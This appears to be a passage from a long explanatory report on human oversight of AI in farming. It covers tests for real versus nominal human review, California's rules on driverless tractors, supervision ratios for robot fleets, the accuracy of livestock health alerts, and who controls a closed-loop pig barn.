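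By writing down the roles and decision thresholds, the group noticed that the hiring system's two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An organisation chart might not have shown this, because both roles were filled. The group concluded that the system needed clearer roles and accountability.

The completed example still lets overseers decide when to intervene. A farm using this system should add a numerical threshold, such as the share of wrongly transcribed words above which the manager must ignore the score. The template shows only what is supposed to happen, so someone could then test the rule by submitting a noisy recording of a strong applicant and checking whether the manager ignores the score.

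### Testing for legal compliance

Regulators face a harder version of the same problem, because they need tests that work for many organisations. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has heard of automation bias. This is easy to do, but an overseer could pass every item and still miss most errors. A longer checklist doesn't solve this, because no checklist can include every detail.

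Experiments measure what overseers catch, but they take time and expertise in psychology. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Some duties have no correct answer to test against. For example, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an auditor can't plant an "unfair" decision without first choosing a definition.

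Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best possible. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist results are unclear. That is sensible for organisations with little money, but passing a checklist isn't enough where a missed error could do serious harm. For yes-or-no decisions, a planted-error test is a fairly cheap addition. Setting the pass mark beforehand prevents the organisation from lowering it after seeing the results.

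Occasional checks may not be enough for British employers. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft guidance does not count ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement.

### Checking a claim of human oversight

Buyers and the public usually see only the claim that a human is in the loop. Crick argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence, and proposes three tests for whether the person's involvement is real. Unless it passes all three, the person's presence may hide the fact that the machine decides.

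- **Controllability** concerns whether people can change what the system does, with the information and time they have. Planted errors and stop drills provide evidence.
- **Authority** concerns whether the organisation lets them use that power. An auditor can look up the last ten overrides and find out whether a manager reversed them or penalised the reviewer.
- **Contestability** concerns the person affected by the decision, who needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to object, and have somewhere effective to take the objection. An auditor can file a test complaint and see whether anyone with the power to change the decision reads it.

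The farm's hiring program could pass the first two tests and fail the third. A manager might read every application carefully and often overrule the scores, while rejected applicants never learn that the program exists.

Wilson and colleagues suggest recognising "humanwashing", the misleading use of claims that a person is "in the loop", by asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person is said to have, and whether any research supports the claim. They consider a claim likely to be humanwashing if the person takes part in decisions but has no evident effect. They also object to the word "loop". In a robot's control loop, a person receives information and sends instructions back, but someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information. A company can therefore truthfully say that a person is "in the loop" even if that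 person has no effect on what the system does.

Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how common this is. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove bad faith, since many organisations have never tested their reviewers. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows a real gap between claim and practice. Most of the employers it examined believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, although the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

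In the regulator's case study, software labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single average hit rate would hide this pattern, so the farm should plant some of its errors among the low scorers, for example by labelling a strong application red.

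A supplier that advertises human oversight should be able to state its reviewers' hit and false alarm rates, how many cases those rates are based on, and when it last ran a stop drill.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Some warning signs appear in ordinary records before anyone runs a test. British regulators have long treated these signs as legally relevant. In 2019, the ICO said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

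| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers never overrule a system that makes measurable errors. | Plant errors. If reviewers miss them, find out whether they lack time, information or skill. |
| They finish faster than anyone could read the case. | Time a careful review, then reduce each person's caseload to match. |
| They open only the cases the system rates highly. | Mix in low-rated cases without their scores, and require a full reading before any rejection. |
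| Their written reasons are blank or identical. | Ask for one relevant fact from the case that the system's output doesn't mention. |
| They disagree with the system often when they can't see its answer, but rarely when they can. | Record their own answer first, and send disagreements to a second reviewer. |
| They catch fewer planted errors each month. | Schedule practice without the AI, and show reviewers what they missed. |
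| One reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. | Have someone review a sample of that person's cases again, without seeing the earlier decisions. |
| Managers question refusals but never approvals. | Question a random sample of both, and stop penalising reasonable refusals. |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A reviewer may be fast because the morning's photographs all show the same obvious thistle. The contractor should investigate before blaming anyone, and repeat the planted-error test after making a change. If reviewers still miss too many errors beside a neighbour's crops, the robots should leave those patches unsprayed until the contractor has a better way to check them.

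## Driverless machines in fields and vineyards

One person can supervise several driverless farm machines because the machines steer themselves and alert the supervisor when something goes wrong. The supervisor is on the loop, since each machine keeps working until it stops itself or somebody stops it. Before work starts, somebody maps the field's boundary, and satellite positioning keeps the machine inside it. Cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect people and obstacles. A machine that meets an obstacle or loses its position stops and sends an alert. The supervisor then looks through the machine's cameras and decides whether it may continue.

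GUSS, a Californian company, makes orchard sprayers that work in much this way. Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* quotes the company's chief operating officer, who describes one person in a pickup truck beside the field watching up to eight sprayers on a laptop. The sprayers move at about 2 miles per hour (3 km/h). If the lidar misses something, a bumper shuts off the engine and locks the brakes on contact. The supervisor also wears a vest that makes any sprayer within 30 feet (9 metres) pause. These safeguards don't all depend on one sensor, unlike the wind limit on the farmer's sprayer. But a worker who walked into the orchard unexpectedly without a vest would have only the lidar and the bumper for protection.

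### Six robots at Hopland

In April 2026, the wine producer Bonterra Organic Estates announced a trial of six Thorvald robots on 200 acres (81 hectares) of vineyard near Hopland, in northern California. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the robots shine ultraviolet light on the vines after dark to damage the DNA of mildew and mould. They carry no chemicals, so they can't cause spray drift. Each robot weighs about 900 pounds (410 kg), a tenth as much as a tractor with spraying equipment, but is still heavy enough to injure someone.

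A person in the vineyard controls the robots, but nobody rides on them. If the 200 acres were a single square, walking from one corner to the opposite one would take about 15 minutes, and the real vineyard is split into separate blocks. The supervisor therefore can't count on reaching a robot in time to prevent harm, and needs a remote stop and robots that also stop by themselves.

This person has little backup from outside oversight. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that her office doesn't register, permit or inspect such machines and keeps no list of them. It learns about new ones from growers, announcements and field days. If robots on several farms developed the same fault, the county would have no records showing it, so the manufacturer would have to notice.

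### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. Berg's *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (2022) traces the requirement to about 1960 and its present wording to 1977. According to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors, which had killed or injured field workers. The state enforced the rule long before AI could drive a tractor. *Driverless Tractors*, an article in the *San Joaquin Agricultural Law Review*, counts 92 citations and $117,125 in fines between 1990 and 1997.

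*Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) reproduces the rule's narrow exception in full. An operator may control the machine without being on it only if it follows a furrow at no more than 2 miles per hour. The operator must also have a good view of its path and any workers nearby, and stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of controls they can reach without climbing. Under this wording, a robot that steers by satellite doesn't qualify, even if someone walks beside it.

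The rule specifies where the operator must be, but not what they must be able to notice or do. A drowsy driver in the seat therefore satisfies it, while a remote supervisor does not, even if they are alert and have good cameras and a remote stop.

### The petitions and the Monarch trial

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow tractors without an operator on board. The board refused in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces workplace safety, found too little research on whether such machines were safe.

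To gather evidence, Cal/OSHA negotiated a trial with Monarch Tractor, a Californian company whose electric tractors can drive themselves. In August 2021, it gave three tractors at two vineyards a temporary exemption from the rule. The trial began with 500 hours in which an operator stayed on the tractor, followed by 500 more in which the operator could supervise from elsewhere on the site. The conditions for this second stage, which Berg's evaluation includes, amount to a detailed supervision plan:

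- The tractor warns people with light and sound when they are 5 to 10 metres away, brakes when they are 2 to 5 metres away, and stops before anyone comes within about 2 metres (7 feet). Its top speed is 5 km/h.
- The supervisor receives live video and an alert whenever the tractor detects someone in its path. They must check the video after every alert and also twice an hour.
- After an emergency stop, the supervisor must speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it.
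- If the tractor fails to warn, brake or stop correctly, the supervisor stops it, and nobody may restart it until somebody has checked it and made any repairs.
- Somebody tests the detection system in the field every morning.

The third condition deals with a weakness of remote supervision. A person lying under the tractor may be out of view of every camera.

Monarch petitioned the board in December 2021 to turn similar conditions into a general exception. The company reported 590 hours of autonomous driving, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg considered this too little evidence, and the arithmetic supports that view. With no injuries in 590 hours, one can be about 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below one injury per 197 hours, or roughly one every five weeks of full-time work.

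The trial also produced little evidence about tractors near workers. When Cal/OSHA inspectors visited in February 2022, they found workers had been removed from the test field. Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later told the board that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when workers wouldn't be there anyway. Agri-Pulse reports that he also blamed Cal/OSHA for keeping workers at least 16 feet (5 metres) from the tractor. The original conditions required only that the tractor brake at that distance.

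The staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board were more sympathetic to the petition. Kernazitskas pointed out that an autonomous tractor's controls may be on a phone or laptop, and that the rule doesn't make clear whether someone using either device is "at the vehicular controls". He recommended an advisory committee. The board refused the petition by four votes to three in June 2022, according to *FWEDA* (2022), a notice from an equipment dealers' association. In its decision, the board called new rules premature and told its staff to follow the Monarch trial.

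The state's plan for gathering evidence therefore depended on one company, Monarch, which laid off 97 workers in November 2025. The exemption was due to expire in August 2026, after five years, unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

### Empty fields and the staff's four options

In an August 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. The agency explained that farms may use driverless machines where no workers are present, because an empty field isn't a workplace under its authority. GUSS's sprayers suit this rule because farms already keep workers away during spraying.

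Godwin thinks that night work like Thorvald's also fits, but Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed this. The person who controls the robots is in the vineyard with them, and if that person counts as a worker in the area, the field isn't empty. A supervisor in a truck outside the field would avoid this problem, but would be further from a robot that needed help.

Someone also has to make sure that nobody enters the field while a driverless machine is working. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which represents farmworkers, told the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board in November 2024 that employers need a policy for keeping workers out, with notices, training and signs. This is a reasonable demand, because a safety case that relies on an empty field fails if a worker comes back for a forgotten jacket.

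For fields with people in them, the memo proposed starting with machines under 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and 2 miles per hour. Thorvald would be too heavy. The manufacturers' association said that none of the machines that board members had recently seen on a tour would qualify. Board member Nola Kennedy preferred to start with jobs that need no workers nearby, such as spraying, whatever the machine weighs. The board then set up an advisory committee without restricting what it could discuss.

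The committee had 26 members from labour, farming, manufacturing, universities and state agencies. It met three times in 2025 and found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. The board's staff then set out four options:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
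2. Require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for self-driving cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each kind of machine before it goes on sale, and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly.
4. Make no new rules for now, and rely on exemptions case by case.

Several industry representatives preferred the fourth option, combined with better use of existing exemptions. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications under an approval scheme would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Investor Connie Bowen said young companies that raise money every 18 months couldn't survive waiting a year or more for permits.

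By 31 August 2026, the board had not proposed a rule. The Mendocino Voice found no item about autonomous equipment on any of the board's agendas that year, and the staff's options document was not public. The subject could next come up at a meeting on 17 September.

### The growers' case and the unions' case

Growers argue that the rule puts the driver in danger. A Cal/OSHA engineer told the board that tractors had caused 14 deaths between 2017 and 2022, nine of them by crushing. A driverless tractor has nobody aboard to die in a rollover or breathe in pesticide. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau adds that similar machines already work without riders in parks and along roads, and that regulators should compare driverless tractors with today's tractors rather than with an ideal. Growers also have trouble finding workers.

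Unions and farmworker groups are more concerned about people on foot. Workers who harvest lettuce or broccoli walk alongside tractors and trailers, often quickly and on uneven ground. Katten noted that dust, mud and branches can block or damage cameras, and that poor phone coverage can interrupt remote control. She also worried that the machines would set a faster pace of work. Berg shared this concern because faster work raises the risk of heat illness. Mitch Steiger of CFT, a union of education workers, argued that the safest tractor would have both the best technology and a person on board to take over. Another objection is that jobs would be lost.

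The unions also distrust the evidence. Agri-Pulse reports that board member David Harrison, a construction union official, criticised the choice of two non-union farms for the trial, saying workers there were the least likely to report a hazard. But unions don't speak for every farmworker. Hernan Hernandez, a former farmworker who runs the California Farmworker Foundation, told the board that workers care about safety but also want the chance to earn more.

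The growers have the better case on night spraying in a closed field, because the driver is the person most exposed and nobody else is there to protect. Their case is much weaker for harvesting, because removing the driver does not by itself protect the people walking beside the machine. But keeping a driver on board doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies to someone who sits on a self-driving tractor all night and hardly ever has to act.

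### The missing data

Miiller describes the dispute as an impasse. Unions want data from Californian farms, but the rule bans the unsupervised work that would produce it. Kevin Bland, another industry representative, called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

Data from elsewhere could help. The manufacturers' association reported 350,000 hours of safe use across more than 40 countries. If that record is complete, the injury rate is below about one in 117,000 hours, with the same 95 per cent confidence. However, board member Laura Stock expected many incidents to go unreported, and a machine's record driving alone across a Midwestern grain field is weak evidence of how safe it would be in a Californian lettuce harvest.

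John Shutske, a farm safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested at the committee's first meeting, which Agri-Pulse covered, that machines record what their sensors detected and how they responded, including in near misses. This would be a better measure than a count of hours without an accident, which doesn't show how a machine avoided one. A near miss can also reveal a fault that thousands of such hours would not.

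California could collect some of this evidence without changing the rule. A tractor may steer itself among workers if an operator sits at the controls, and its log could record each time the operator had to brake because the machine hadn't. Tests with dummies in empty fields could show how reliably it detects someone crouching in dust or darkness. Neither method would show whether a remote supervisor notices trouble in time, so the state would still need a limited trial of remote supervision among workers, preferably one where they could report problems without fear of losing their jobs.

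### The European approach

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, doesn't require a person at the controls of an autonomous machine. According to CEMA, the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, the regulation provides for a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection, and a lost connection must not make it dangerous.

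The regulation also requires an outside body to approve safety systems whose behaviour changes through machine learning. CEMA expected the AI Act to add duties for these systems, but the EU has since reduced that law's requirements for machinery.

A GUSS supervisor with a laptop broadly fits the European model, but the same arrangement would break California's rule if workers were in the orchard. The European approach suits remote work better because it concerns what the supervisor can learn and do. However, its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, so a farm still has to decide how many machines one person can watch.

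Growers in California want the state to accept machines that meet international standards, such as ISO 18497. The 2018 edition called for obstacle detection, alarms, a remote or local stop and "adequate supervision", but Kernazitskas noted that it set no specific benchmarks. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) has replaced that edition. It again sets out design principles, but doesn't cover detailed requirements, testing or public roads. Companion parts deal with obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. A buyer who hears that a tractor "follows ISO 18497" should therefore ask for test results, such as how far away it detects a crouching worker at dusk.

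### Planning supervision for a fleet

Suppose a vineyard company wants to run 12 driverless tractors at night, mowing and spraying at 5 km/h in fields closed to workers. It has to decide what the tractors must do by themselves and how many supervisors it needs.

A tractor's stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is how quickly it slows down. The table assumes the tractor slows by 2 metres per second every second, which the company should check on wet grass and slopes.

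| Who reacts | Delay | Distance at 5 km/h | Distance at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tractor | 0.5 seconds | 1.2 m | 3.3 m |
| A supervisor already watching its camera | 3 seconds | 4.6 m | 10.3 m |
| A supervisor who first has to open an alert | 20 seconds | 28 m | 57 m |

A person walking towards the tractor at 5 km/h covers another 1.7 metres while it stops. To leave a gap of 2 metres, the tractor has to start braking when the person is about 4.9 metres away, which is just inside the 5 metres that Cal/OSHA set for Monarch. At 10 km/h, the tractor would have to start braking at about 8 metres. The supervisor is too slow to prevent most collisions, so the tractors must brake by themselves. People are more useful for deciding whether a tractor may restart and for noticing problems that its sensors miss.

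The number of supervisors depends mainly on how often the tractors stop. Suppose each stop takes 2.5 minutes to deal with, and the supervisor also checks each tractor's video for one minute twice an hour. If this work may fill only half of each hour, to leave time for busy periods and for checking the wind and the gates, the company needs:

| Stops per tractor per hour | Supervisor's time per tractor per hour | Tractors per supervisor | Supervisors for 12 tractors |
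|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 minutes | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 minutes | 9 | 2 |

By this calculation, one person could supervise eight machines, the most that GUSS describes, only if each needed less than four minutes an hour.

These ratios wouldn't hold in a field full of workers. Monarch's tractors detected people about 69 times an hour. Some of those detections may have come from deliberate tests, but if each one produced an alert that took ten seconds to check, one supervisor could handle only two tractors.

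At one hearing, board members asked what would happen if eight tractors stopped at once or the operator needed a toilet break. If a positioning fault stopped all six of one supervisor's tractors, the last would wait 12.5 minutes for attention. The wait would delay work but harm nobody, provided the nozzles close when the tractors stop. If one supervisor took a break, the other would have 12 tractors, which need 54 minutes of attention an hour. That might be manageable for five minutes but not for a whole meal, so half the tractors should pause during meals.

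The company can write its rules so that a slow supervisor delays work instead of causing harm:

| Event | What the tractor does by itself | What the supervisor does before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| It detects a person in the closed field. | It brakes and stops, and the other tractors in that field stop too. | Finds the person, and makes sure that everyone has left |
| It loses its connection or position. | It stops and closes the nozzles. | Goes to the tractor if its cameras don't work |
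| It reaches the mapped boundary unexpectedly. | It stops. | Finds out whether the map or the positioning is wrong |
| Its two wind sensors disagree. | It stops spraying. | Measures the wind by hand and has the faulty sensor replaced |
| The supervisor doesn't answer a prompt within 15 minutes. | All of that supervisor's tractors stop. | Hands over to a colleague if they are too tired to continue |

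The company should start with three tractors per supervisor and record how often they stop and how long each stop takes. If stops become rarer, it can consider giving each supervisor more tractors. Before it does, someone should put a dummy in each tractor's path at night and check that the tractor stops, because a tractor with a dirty camera may also stop less often if it fails to detect obstacles.

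## Farm judgment: yield forecasts, livestock monitoring and advice

A driverless tractor does a job that somebody has already chosen. Other farm software influences what people choose to do, by estimating the size of a harvest, warning that a cow may be ill or recommending when to irrigate. Farmers may hire too many pickers if they trust a bad forecast, or lose an animal if they ignore a correct warning.

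### When a manager corrects the camera

Suppose a camera counts the fruit in one block of an orchard. The manager, who knows the block well, cuts the count by 14 per cent and comes closer to the true yield than the camera did.

The manager's figure was 86 per cent of the camera's count, so it was more accurate only if the true yield was below 93 per cent of that count. If the true yield had been 95 per cent of the count, the manager's correction would have nearly doubled the error.

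Interviews with managers are a good way to learn what they know that a camera doesn't record, and how they use it. But interviews can't establish how often managers improve on the software, because people tend to remember the corrections that worked, and a story about one block leaves out the blocks where the manager's hunch was wrong. Even if true, such a story would show only that human judgment can sometimes improve a forecast.

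A farm can easily test whether its manager's corrections make the camera's counts more accurate. Before the harvest, the manager writes down an estimate for each block, then looks at the camera's count and records any correction and the reason for it. After the harvest, the farm compares the estimate, the count and the corrected figure with the actual yield. If the corrections help only in blocks of old, leafy trees, the manager can keep correcting those counts and leave the others alone.

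Sparrow, Howard and Degeling (2021), in *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, ask what farmers should do when a usually reliable system's advice goes against their considered judgment. They leave the question open, but warn that trusting such a system too much or too little can cause accidents. The orchard example suggests part of an answer, which is to ask whether the person has information that the software lacks. A farmer who knows that a pipe leaks in the lower field has a good reason to reject the irrigation advice for that field. A farmer who is only surprised by the advice could try it on a few rows first.

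### Sensors, alerts and closed loops

Precision livestock farming monitors animals continuously with software and sensors, which may be collars, ear tags, cameras, microphones or devices inside the animal. The software compares the readings with a target, or with what is normal for that animal, to find differences that matter. *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) sorts 151 sensor systems for dairy cows into four levels of development: taking a measurement, interpreting it, combining it with other information, and making a decision. Systems at higher levels leave less judgment to the farmer.

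Livestock monitoring systems can work as open or closed loops. In an open loop, the software sends an alert and the farmer investigates. In a closed loop, the software changes the feed or the ventilation by itself, which can leave farmers "in the dark" about why. Elliott and Werkheiser use this distinction in *A framework for transparency in precision livestock farming* to explain how much farmers need to know about a system. It also affects what goes wrong when nobody is paying attention. In an open loop, a cow goes untreated because nobody reads the alert. In a closed loop, a system with a faulty thermometer keeps heating or cooling the barn based on wrong readings.

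A milking robot decides whether to let a cow in and milks her without human approval, but it also produces a list of possibly ill cows for a person to check. According to *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*, robots make up 50 to 70 per cent of newly installed milking systems in Germany.

### How often the alerts are right

Mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, is one of the most important diseases of dairy cows. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) followed up 102 mastitis alerts on nine German farms. The alerts came from smaXtec, a commercial system that measures temperature and movement with a sensor in one of the cow's stomach chambers and uses AI to look for departures from her normal pattern. Farm staff examined each cow after the alert, and the researchers asked four days later whether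 she had become ill.

Only 40 of the 102 cows had visible mastitis at the examination or developed it in those four days. When they planned the study, the researchers had expected about 80 per cent of alerts to be right. Results varied between farms, from one where all nine alerts were right to two others, with 11 alerts between them, where none were.

Staff treated 39 of the 62 cows that never showed mastitis, mostly with anti-inflammatory drugs, and gave seven of them antibiotics. Some of these treatments may have prevented the disease, in which case the alert was useful. Some cows may also have had an infection without visible signs, which the study would have counted as a false alarm. Even so, Pries and colleagues conclude that an alert should never be the only reason to treat a cow.

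An alert system can be useful even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose a herd of 500 cows has 73 cases of mastitis a year, which is close to the average rate on these farms. The system catches 80 per cent of them, or 58, and raises a false alarm about each healthy cow only once every 2,000 days on average. With so many healthy cows, that still adds up to about 91 false alarms a year, so only 39 per cent of the alerts are right. Checking three cows a week to find one or two sick ones is a good use of a farmer's time, but giving all three antibiotics would mean treating healthy cows unnecessarily.

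Checking an alert also requires information the sensor doesn't have. All nine farms had a second method, such as a quick test of the milk for signs of inflammation. They could not have checked the alert by studying the software, because smaXtec keeps its algorithm secret, even from the researchers.

Milking robots have a similar problem. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, a study of Bavarian herds, found that the robots flagged many healthy cows as having mastitis. Farmers then throw away good milk, spend time examining udders and lose confidence in the list of flagged cows, which they are supposed to work through at least twice a day.

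*Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a study in which only 21 per cent of disease alerts led dairy farmers to go and look at the cow. Farmers were more likely to check when there were fewer than 20 alerts a day, when the cow was near calving, and on weekdays. It is sensible to give priority to cows near calving, but a farm that often skips alerts on Sundays needs another person that day or fewer alerts.

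Penn State Extension says farmers can usually shorten the list by changing the alert thresholds. It also says companies designed some alerts using smaller European herds. A large American farm may therefore need different settings. But a stricter threshold misses more sick cows, and the alert list can't show which ones. Pries and colleagues couldn't count the missed cases either, because nobody examined the cows without alerts every day. A farm should therefore record every sick cow, including those found without an alert. If alerts led to five cases last month and workers found another ten without them, the system caught at most a third.

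The farmer still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, what evidence confirms an illness, and whether to treat a cow, wait or call a vet. These decisions require weighing costs, pain and the overuse of antibiotics, and a temperature reading isn't enough to determine how much each should count.

### Sensors that nobody has checked

Few buyers can find independent evidence that a livestock sensor works. Outside researchers had validated only 5 per cent of the sensor systems on sale for pigs, according to a Scottish policy brief by Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025), *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*. The figure comes from a review by Gómez, Stygar and colleagues (2021), *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production*, which found 83 products, about four of them validated. Tuyttens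 and colleagues put the figure at 14 per cent for systems that assess the welfare of dairy cows.

The differences between the nine German farms suggest that even a validated sensor may not work everywhere. Some sensors may also be accurate without having been validated. A buyer should ask where the supplier tested the product and on what kind of animal, then try it on their own farm before relying on it.

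The devices can also hurt the animals they monitor. Some companies have adapted cattle sensors for smaller species, and a heavy or awkward device can injure an animal or change how others treat it. Researchers who tracked chickens had to redesign their tags after the birds developed injuries. The new tags solved that problem, but red mites then colonised them.

Baxter and colleagues want livestock sensors to meet quality standards like those for human wearables. Tuyttens and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5 per cent of those wearables have had formal scientific validation, so medical devices are a better model than fitness trackers. It would be cheaper to make suppliers publish the conditions in which they have and haven't tested a product, and pay for losses when it fails in conditions they said it could handle.

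### Fewer visits to the animals

Automated milking and feeding could give farmers more time to observe their animals, but Tuyttens and colleagues think it more likely that competition will push farms to keep more animals with the same number of workers. They also point out that machines take over pleasant or neutral contact, such as feeding, while people still vaccinate and move the animals. Animals that meet people only for these tasks may become more afraid of them.

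Some farmers report the opposite. Norwegian sheep farmers told Reeves and colleagues that technology gave them more control and improved their relationship with their sheep, partly because they could track the animals by satellite. Baxter and colleagues consider this relationship rather one-sided, since it consisted largely of watching the sheep and making better decisions about them. Even so, sheep on a mountainside may benefit more from a farmer who knows where they are than from one who wants closer contact but can't find them.

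Workers may also lose the ability to recognise a sick animal, much as some doctors seem to find fewer growths without AI once they are used to working with it. Tuyttens and colleagues describe this loss of skill as a threat, not a measured effect. It would matter most when the technology fails. They cite research that found breakdowns to be a risk factor for neglect on Danish pig and cattle farms. To keep the skill, workers can walk through the barn and note which animals worry them before they open the alert list. The farm can then compare the two lists, which also shows what the sensors miss.

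Relying on a sensor is reasonable where it does the job better than a person. In one survey, 15 per cent of dairy farmers relied on sensors alone to decide when to inseminate a cow. Commercial sensors for this purpose are at least as accurate as people watching the herd, so these farmers may well be right, but it would be a mistake to rely on mastitis alerts in the same way.

### Suppliers who share the control

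Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Robots in Agriculture*, argue that farmers can lose control to the companies that sell them machines. Farmers who need advanced equipment already sign contracts that severely restrict how they may use it. Robots are likely to make this worse, because they contain more proprietary software and depend more on the supplier's computer systems. A supplier that can change an alert threshold through a software update has some control over which cows the farmer examines.

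Data gives suppliers another kind of power. In an example from Sparrow and colleagues, a company that sells water learns how dry a farmer's soil is from the farmer's own tractors or drones. The company can then raise its price, because the farmer can no longer bluff about walking away. A firm that leases out tractors with soil sensors could also use the readings to speculate on crop prices. In both cases the farmer would still make the decisions, but with worse options to choose from.

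Some manufacturers also prevent owners from making basic repairs, which has led to a campaign for a "right to repair". Depending on a small company carries a different risk. Baxter and colleagues report that farmers who adopt technology early often buy from start-ups that don't survive, and are left with expensive equipment that nobody can service or update.

Sparrow and Howard suggest that governments could require agricultural robots to run open-source software, though they expect manufacturers to object. They think it more plausible that farmers could keep and control the data their robots produce. This would help farmers bargain, but they still couldn't tell why the system issued an alert about a cow. Farmers can also ask for contracts that guarantee notice of any update that changes alerts or targets, a way to reverse it, a copy of the data in a usable form, and basic functions that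 keep working if the supplier closes.

### The case for automating farm work

The same philosophers see a strong ethical case for eliminating jobs that are "dull, dirty, and dangerous", and some farm work is all three. Milking, for example, wears people out, and Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016), in *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, note that conventional milking exposes farmers to health problems. Robots can also make a farmer's hours more flexible. Without robots, farms that can't find enough workers may have to rely on exhausted people.

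Animals could benefit too. Sparrow and Howard mention feeding suited to each animal, faster detection of illness and quicker treatment. Elliott and Werkheiser add that monitoring from a distance may spare animals that find people stressful. The German study provides some evidence of faster detection, since the alert came before the farmer's diagnosis in five of eight severe cases. But Tuyttens and colleagues found little evidence of a large improvement in welfare on commercial farms, where the best-selling products serve production. For instance, 49 per cent of Italian dairy farms had automatic systems to detect when cows were ready to breed, and 0.2 per cent had them to detect problems with walking.

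Sparrow and Howard also worry that robots will often work with few human witnesses, so that organisations come to tolerate more harm to animals. Sensors could make this problem better or worse, depending on who sees the records. Sending a lameness log to the vet every week, rather than leaving it on the supplier's server, gives another person the chance to notice harm.

The two philosophers stress that both the benefits and the risks depend on how a farm uses the technology. A robot that saves two hours a day improves care if the farmer spends one of those hours with the animals, but it may worsen care if the farm uses both to manage another hundred cows.

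### Who controls a closed-loop barn?

Suppose a barn holds 1,000 pigs, and software adjusts the fans, heating and feed to reach a target temperature and growth rate at the lowest cost, without the farmer approving each change first. The barn is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the barn responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. Tracing means that at least one person understands the barn and accepts responsibility for its effects.

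The pigs' welfare is one of those reasons, whatever the owner wants, even though the pigs can't state it. Welfare also involves more than growth, since a pig can gain weight on schedule in a bare pen with nothing to root in. *A Step Too Far?*, a study of public attitudes to farm robots, groups the requirements of welfare into good health, few unpleasant feelings along with normal pleasures, and a reasonably natural life. Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World*, warn that if monitoring keeps concentrating on health and productivity, those two may come to define welfare.

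As with the spraying robot, the way to test tracking is to change one fact and see whether the barn's behaviour changes with it.

| What changes | What the pigs' welfare calls for | What this barn does |
|---|---|---|
| The air gets hotter. | More ventilation | Speeds up the fans |
| Ammonia builds up on a cold night, but the temperature is on target. | More fresh air, even if heating costs rise | Keeps ventilation low to save heat |
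| A draught makes the pigs in one corner huddle together. | Someone to find and block the draught | Nothing, because the thermometer is elsewhere |
| One lame pig stops eating. | An examination that day | Nothing, because the average feed intake hardly moves |
| The pigs have no straw. | Straw or something else to root in | Nothing, because it controls only air, heat and feed |

The barn tracks heat but fails the other four tests. An ammonia sensor would fix one failure if the farmer also set an ammonia limit that the software may not exceed to save money. A person who walks through the barn every morning could deal with the draught, the lame pig and the straw. Tracking applies to the farm as a whole, so a fairly simple controller with an attentive farmer can do better than a sophisticated one that nobody checks. Elliott and Werkheiser suggest letting farmers choose the temperature, the amount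 of feed and the expected level of activity. This gives up some efficiency, but it means that somebody has thought about the targets.

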